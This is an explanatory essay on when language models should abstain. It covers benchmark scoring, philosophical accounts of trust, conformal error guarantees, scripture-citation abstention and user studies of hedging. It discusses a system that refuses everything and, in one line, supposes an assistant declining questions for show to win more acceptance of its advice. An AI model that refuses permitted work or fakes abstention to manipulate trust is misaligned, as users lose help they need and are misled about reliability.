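*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for comparing language models on both knowledge and abstention. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics and come from academic and industry sources. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, publishes the results as an index from −100 to 100. The index rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. A score of 0 means that a model gave as many correct answers as wrong ones. The error penalty is therefore 1, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%, and a system that never answers would score 0.

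In April 2026, GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" setting had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's page, answering 57% of questions correctly. Even if all its other responses had been wrong, it would have scored 14 on the index. Any model that answers more than half the questions correctly can score above zero, the score for answering nothing, without ever abstaining, so a positive score doesn't show that a model can tell when to answer.

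The lowest hallucination rate at that time was 17%, for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20. None of the three most accurate entries had one of the three lowest hallucination rates. By June, Artificial Analysis listed a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, and 12% for the next lowest entry. A system that never answered would score 0%, so a rate this low means little without the model's accuracy.

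A stricter penalty would make abstention matter more for the most accurate models. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly. At a penalty of 3, it would score higher than it would by always abstaining only if it got fewer than 19% of the questions wrong, which means abstaining on at least 24%. At a penalty of 9, it could get only about 6% wrong and would have to abstain on nearly all the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

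## Whether admitted uncertainty makes a system worth trusting

Even if a model accurately estimated how likely each of its answers was to be right and abstained whenever it should, its users would still have to decide whether to trust it. Many philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance. In *How To Be Trustworthy*, a review of a book by the philosopher Katherine Hawley, Lewendon-Evans points out that people rely on a phone's alarm to wake them, but it would be a stretch to say they trust it. They would be annoyed if the alarm failed, but they might feel betrayed if a friend forgot to wake them.

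Hawley (2019), in *How to be trustworthy*, uses commitment to explain the difference between trust and reliance. People who trust a friend to wake them believe she has committed to doing so, and they count on her to follow through. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work. She may be a reliable source of leftovers, but she breaks no commitment if she eats everything herself one day. For Hawley, being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments.

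One way to avoid breaking promises is to promise very little. Hawley treats care about what to promise as part of being trustworthy, and holds that people who take on too much become untrustworthy even if they mean well. Good promisors keep their promises, but they also "make the right promises in the first place", as Narbona (2020) quotes from Hawley's book in *In order to be trustworthy, raise proper expectations*. That requires some idea of what they can deliver, so on this account a trustworthy source needs to know its limits.

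Hawley also regards an assertion as a promise to speak truthfully, which the speaker keeps or breaks in the act of speaking. By this standard, if the invented systems face the same 100 questions, System A makes 100 promises and breaks 40. System D, which answers only the easy questions, makes 50 and breaks five. System B, which never answers, makes no promises about the world and so breaks none, although its "I don't know" may be a false statement about itself.

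### A commitment to answer

B's record looks less perfect if we count unspoken commitments. A best friend may never have promised to help in a crisis, but the University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* explains that it would be right to feel betrayed if they didn't turn up, because of the role they have come to play. A company that offers a program as an assistant gives it a role too. If a bank replaced its telephone helpline with System B, every reply would let customers down. Goody-2, the satirical chatbot that declines every request, lets nobody down as long as people know it is a joke, but it would if it were sold as a customer service agent.

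A defender of B can reply that people sometimes expect things that nobody committed to providing. Hawley agrees that being trustworthy doesn't require meeting every expectation. A company could announce that its assistant answers only from the company's manuals, and the assistant could then decline to discuss the weather without breaking any commitment. But a company that disclaims every question isn't offering an assistant. Hawley accepts that avoiding new commitments has drawbacks, and *How to be Trustworthy* (2019), the University of St Andrews' announcement of the book, mentions people who become bad friends, colleagues or parents because they take on too few. A silent system whose makers promise nothing isn't untrustworthy, but it can't help anyone who needs it.

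It is less clear who has made the commitment. If a language model is more like an alarm than a friend, the promise must come from the company that supplies it. Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups such as companies. In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) concedes that these doubts put the burden of proof on anyone who believes in group trust, but defends the idea with an account based on commitments. Users don't need to settle that dispute, because a company can promise something definite, such as that no more than 10% of its assistant's answers will be wrong, and others can check whether it kept the promise. Whether it should make that promise depends on the assistant's results on questions that somebody has already marked.

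### What a good record leaves open

Suppose the company finds that its assistant is well calibrated. Of 100 test answers given with 90% confidence, 90 were right. The other ten may be random slips, or they may be common misconceptions that the model learned as facts. If they are misconceptions, the model will give the same false answer with the same confidence to everyone who asks, so asking again won't expose the error. The test also counts each question once, even though a million people might ask one of those ten.

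A system can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for particular groups. System C's constant "60% sure", for example, is too high for people who ask only hard questions. If the assistant is right on 90% of questions in English and 70% in Arabic, "80% sure" may be accurate overall, but it overstates the accuracy of the Arabic answers.

In *Sacred or Synthetic*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) tested models on rulings from the different schools of Islamic law. Accuracy and abstention varied with the model, the language and the legal school, and every model did worse in Arabic. They don't report calibration for each group, but a model whose confidence didn't fall along with its accuracy would be overconfident in Arabic. A company can check calibration separately for each language if it has enough marked questions in each, but it can't check every combination of language,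 topic and type of user.

The remaining problem is that a system can judge well when to abstain on a test but poorly on the questions people ask later. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, a selector that chose well on one set of trivia questions did slightly worse on another set than if it had answered none of them, because its probabilities were too high for the new questions.

### Turning a record into a guarantee

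Statisticians can use questions that have already been graded to make a guarantee about the next one. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to language models. The system scores each answer, for instance by generating ten more answers to the same question and counting how many agree with the first. It abstains if the score is below a threshold λ.

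To set the threshold, an operator needs n questions with known answers, called the calibration set, and a limit α on the error rate. Let W(λ) be the number of these questions that the system would answer wrongly at threshold λ. Abstentions don't count as errors. The operator picks the lowest threshold for which

(W(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 questions and a limit of 10%, the system may answer at most nine of them wrongly.

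The extra 1 accounts for the user's new question, which joins the 99 to make 100. If all 100 come from the same source in no particular order, the new one is equally likely to be any of them. A threshold that allows at most ten wrong answers among the 100 therefore gives the new question at most a 10% chance of a wrong answer. The operator doesn't know whether the system will answer the new question correctly, so the rule counts that answer as wrong, which can only make the threshold stricter.

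The method requires no knowledge of how the model works or whether its scores are good. Poor scores or too little evidence lead to more abstention. For a limit of 5%, the formula can't be satisfied with fewer than 19 calibration questions, even if the system gets none wrong. When Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used 10 or 15 calibration questions with that limit, the system abstained on everything. With 20 questions and one of their scores, it answered about 64% of the test.

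The 10% limit applies to the average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. An operator with an unusually easy set could choose too low a threshold and exceed the limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also test stricter rules, which keep the probability of such a failure below a chosen level.

### A limit on errors, and what it limits

The limit applies to errors as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. A system that always abstains meets any limit, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who has received an answer wants to know the selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, which can be much higher. If a system answers only 20% of questions and gives wrong answers to 10% of all questions, half its answers are wrong.

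*IslamicLegalBench* (2026) mentions a test in which Gemini abstained on 90% of questions and answered 1% incorrectly. If it answered the remaining 9% correctly, about one in ten of its answers was wrong.

There is a mathematical reason to limit errors among all questions rather than only among those answered. Raising the threshold can only remove answers, so it never increases the number of errors, but it can increase selective risk, the share of answers that are wrong. If a system gives ten answers, one of them wrong, and a higher threshold removes five of the right ones, its selective risk rises from 10% to 20%. The simple rule for choosing a threshold relies on the quantity it controls never rising with the threshold. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that the search procedure in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, which aims to limit selective risk, may therefore fail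 to find a threshold that meets the limit.

Their results show how much the distinction matters. They tested an early Gemini Pro model on short-answer trivia questions, using calibration sets of 800. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| Limit on errors among all questions | Score used | Questions answered | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers |
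|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Model's estimate of how many samples agree | 88.5% | 14.2% | about 16% |
| 10% | Model's estimate of how many samples agree | 34.7% | 7.1% | about 20% |
| 10% | Probability of the answer's words | 45.6% | 6.2% | about 14% |
| 10% | Plain count of samples that agree | 0% | 0% | undefined |

Every row stays within its error limit. But with the first score, halving the limit eliminated more than half the answers and didn't make the remaining ones more accurate. The test had only about 200 questions, so the apparent rise from 16% to 20% may be chance. The plain count stayed within the limit by never answering. The rule would produce this result if even the answers on which all ten samples agreed were wrong too often to meet the limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues warn that agreement can't reveal an error when the model is completely sure of it.

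The method worked much better on puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, given where witnesses saw them during the day. With the plain count and 3,200 calibration questions, lowering the limit from 10% to 5% reduced the share of the system's answers that were wrong from about 7% to 2.5%. The system still answered about 60% of the puzzles. The mathematics was the same for both tests, so the method was more useful here because the score better separated right answers from wrong ones.

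The guarantee also requires the new question to come from the same source as the calibration set. Suppose 90% of the calibration questions are common and 10% are rare, and the system answers 5% of the common ones and half of the rare ones wrongly. The overall error rate is 9.5%, within a limit of 10%. If rare questions later make up half the total, the rate rises to 27.5% with no change in the model or the threshold. Someone who asks only rare questions gets a wrong answer half the time even before the mix changes. The operator can recalibrate, but this requires fresh questions with known answers, and the operator may not notice the change in time.

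### Quoting scripture

Quotations from scripture make a good test case because readers may care a lot about the exact words. Language models sometimes misquote the Qur'an and Hadiths (reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did). The IslamicEval 2025 competition tested systems on such passages but required them to label every one. Rushdi, Khan and Akengin added the option to abstain in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*. They combined seven sets of model outputs, some already public and some from their own runs of models from different families. If the seven disagree too much about a passage, the system withholds its label.

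Their guarantee covers selective risk, the error rate among the labels that a user actually sees. They set the threshold on part of the data with a Clopper–Pearson bound, which gives the highest true error rate that is plausible given the errors observed. If six of 100 labels are wrong, for example, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11.5%, at the 95% level. The bound must be higher if researchers try several thresholds and keep the best, since one may look good by luck. With ten thresholds, the standard correction raises the limit to about 15%.

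When the system abstained on 44% of passages, 94% of its remaining labels were correct. Out of 100 passages, it would label about 53 correctly and 3 wrongly, and leave 44 for someone to look up. If a correct label earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, the system scores better than one that always abstains as long as a wrong label loses less than about 16 points. Rushdi and colleagues consider a fabricated verse worse than an ordinary hallucination, and a publisher of religious texts might well set the penalty above 16, in which case it should check every quotation by hand.

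The system exceeded the competition's reference score once it abstained on 14% of passages. The comparison isn't fair, because the competitors had to label every passage, including the most doubtful ones. Rushdi and colleagues had no access to the answers to the final test and used their results on the development set instead, so they present the published scores only as reference lines.

Comparing models from different families should catch many invented quotations, since separate models are unlikely to invent the same verse. It may not catch a misquotation that is common online and that all seven models have learned. IslamicEval 2026's *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* describes a new edition of the task that divides citations into four kinds of fragment, including a Hadith's chain of transmitters and the source the model claims for it, and also tests whether a citation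 is relevant. A threshold set on the 2025 passages carries no guarantee for these tasks until somebody recalibrates it.

### What people hear

An accurate warning helps only if people understand it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge from a model's language whether its answer is right. The study used 350 multiple-choice questions each for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and 336 trivia questions for a version of GPT-4o. The questions covered the range of the models' internal confidence, so many were hard, and the models got between 50% and 63% right.

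In the first experiment, 122 people saw questions with the model's answer and its usual explanation, but not its internal confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They tended to overestimate the model's accuracy, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than its internal confidence did. The explanations left out information about reliability that the models' internal confidence contained.

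In the second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations at three levels of expressed confidence and three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. But when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are old, and most participants knew little about the subjects, so they probably relied more on wording than experts would. Still, this is good evidence that hedges can help when they appear on the answers that warrant them.

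Research on hedging in general is more mixed. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kim, Liao and colleagues as showing that first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but...", can reduce over-reliance when people look up facts. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate.

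Hedging can reduce over-reliance without improving accuracy. Suppose someone accepts all 100 of System A's answers, 60 right and 40 wrong. If a hedge on every answer makes this person reject half of them at random, they will accept only 20 wrong answers, which halves their over-reliance, but they will also reject 30 right ones. If they then answer the rejected questions themselves and get 60% right, they end up with 60 correct answers, as before. Hedges improve the total only if they lead people to reject mainly wrong answers and people can do better on those questions by themselves. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also describes a case in which people gained nothing because they struggled with the same questions on which the AI had low confidence.

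Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", which means nearly the same thing. The individual percentages may be imprecise, but the contrast between the extremes is large.

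At 4%, a hedge has almost the same effect as an abstention. This weakens the argument that a system should give all its guesses with labels and let users decide. A guess with a 50% chance of being right could help somebody brainstorming, but most people would discard it if it came with "I'm not sure, maybe". A number might convey the 50% more precisely, if people use it as a probability.

More detailed uncertainty signals don't necessarily help. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared showing people uncertainty about individual words or word fragments, about the relations an answer describes, and about the whole answer. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often but didn't make them better at finding its errors. Marking relations made them click fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have treated the display as a substitute for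 checking, which is dangerous if the model is confidently wrong.

An assistant's answers can also affect whether its users admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people were less willing to suspend judgement when they had advice from an AI, even if the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. One of its studies analysed 812 responses from people with or without access to a language model. System A always answers, so its users may become less willing to say they don't know.

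### Do people prefer an adviser that always answers?

A company might still worry that users will leave an assistant that admits uncertainty for one that doesn't. Wolczynski and colleagues cite studies in which refusals on safety grounds frustrated people. Their own experiment tests abstention more directly, using a series of personal finance decisions that participants made with advice from an AI. The AI advised one group every time. It told the other group that it would advise selectively, and it sometimes abstained.

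Abstention made people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance more likely to accept the advice they did get, but it tended to have the opposite effect on people who considered themselves less knowledgeable. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort. Self-described experts have to weigh each recommendation against their own opinion, and abstention gives them a rest from this. When advice came every time, they accepted less of it as the experiment went on, and abstention reduced that decline. People with less confidence in their knowledge don't get this rest, because they must then make an unfamiliar decision without help.

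So people don't uniformly prefer constant advice. But the experiment also shows that abstention can make people more willing to accept advice even when it isn't a sign of reliability. The AI abstained at random, so its abstentions carried no information about when it was likely to be wrong, and its advice was equally good in both groups. Yet the self-described experts were more receptive when it sometimes abstained. This did no harm here because all the advice was sound, and exploratory results suggest that it improved these participants' decisions. With a worse adviser, the same effect would lead people to accept more bad advice. A company could exploit this by having its assistant decline a few questions for show.

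Relying on "I'm completely sure" and ignoring "I'm not sure" is sensible if the words match the speaker's record, so the large effect of confident phrases isn't by itself evidence of a bad preference. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a finding by Rechkemmer and Yin that stated confidence affected whether people believed an answer was correct, but the accuracy they had observed had more influence on whether they accepted it. Participants in the finance experiment had no such record to go on, because they never learned whether any decision was right. Many people who ask a chatbot for advice are in the same position, and they can judge it only by how it sounds unless somebody else has checked its answers.
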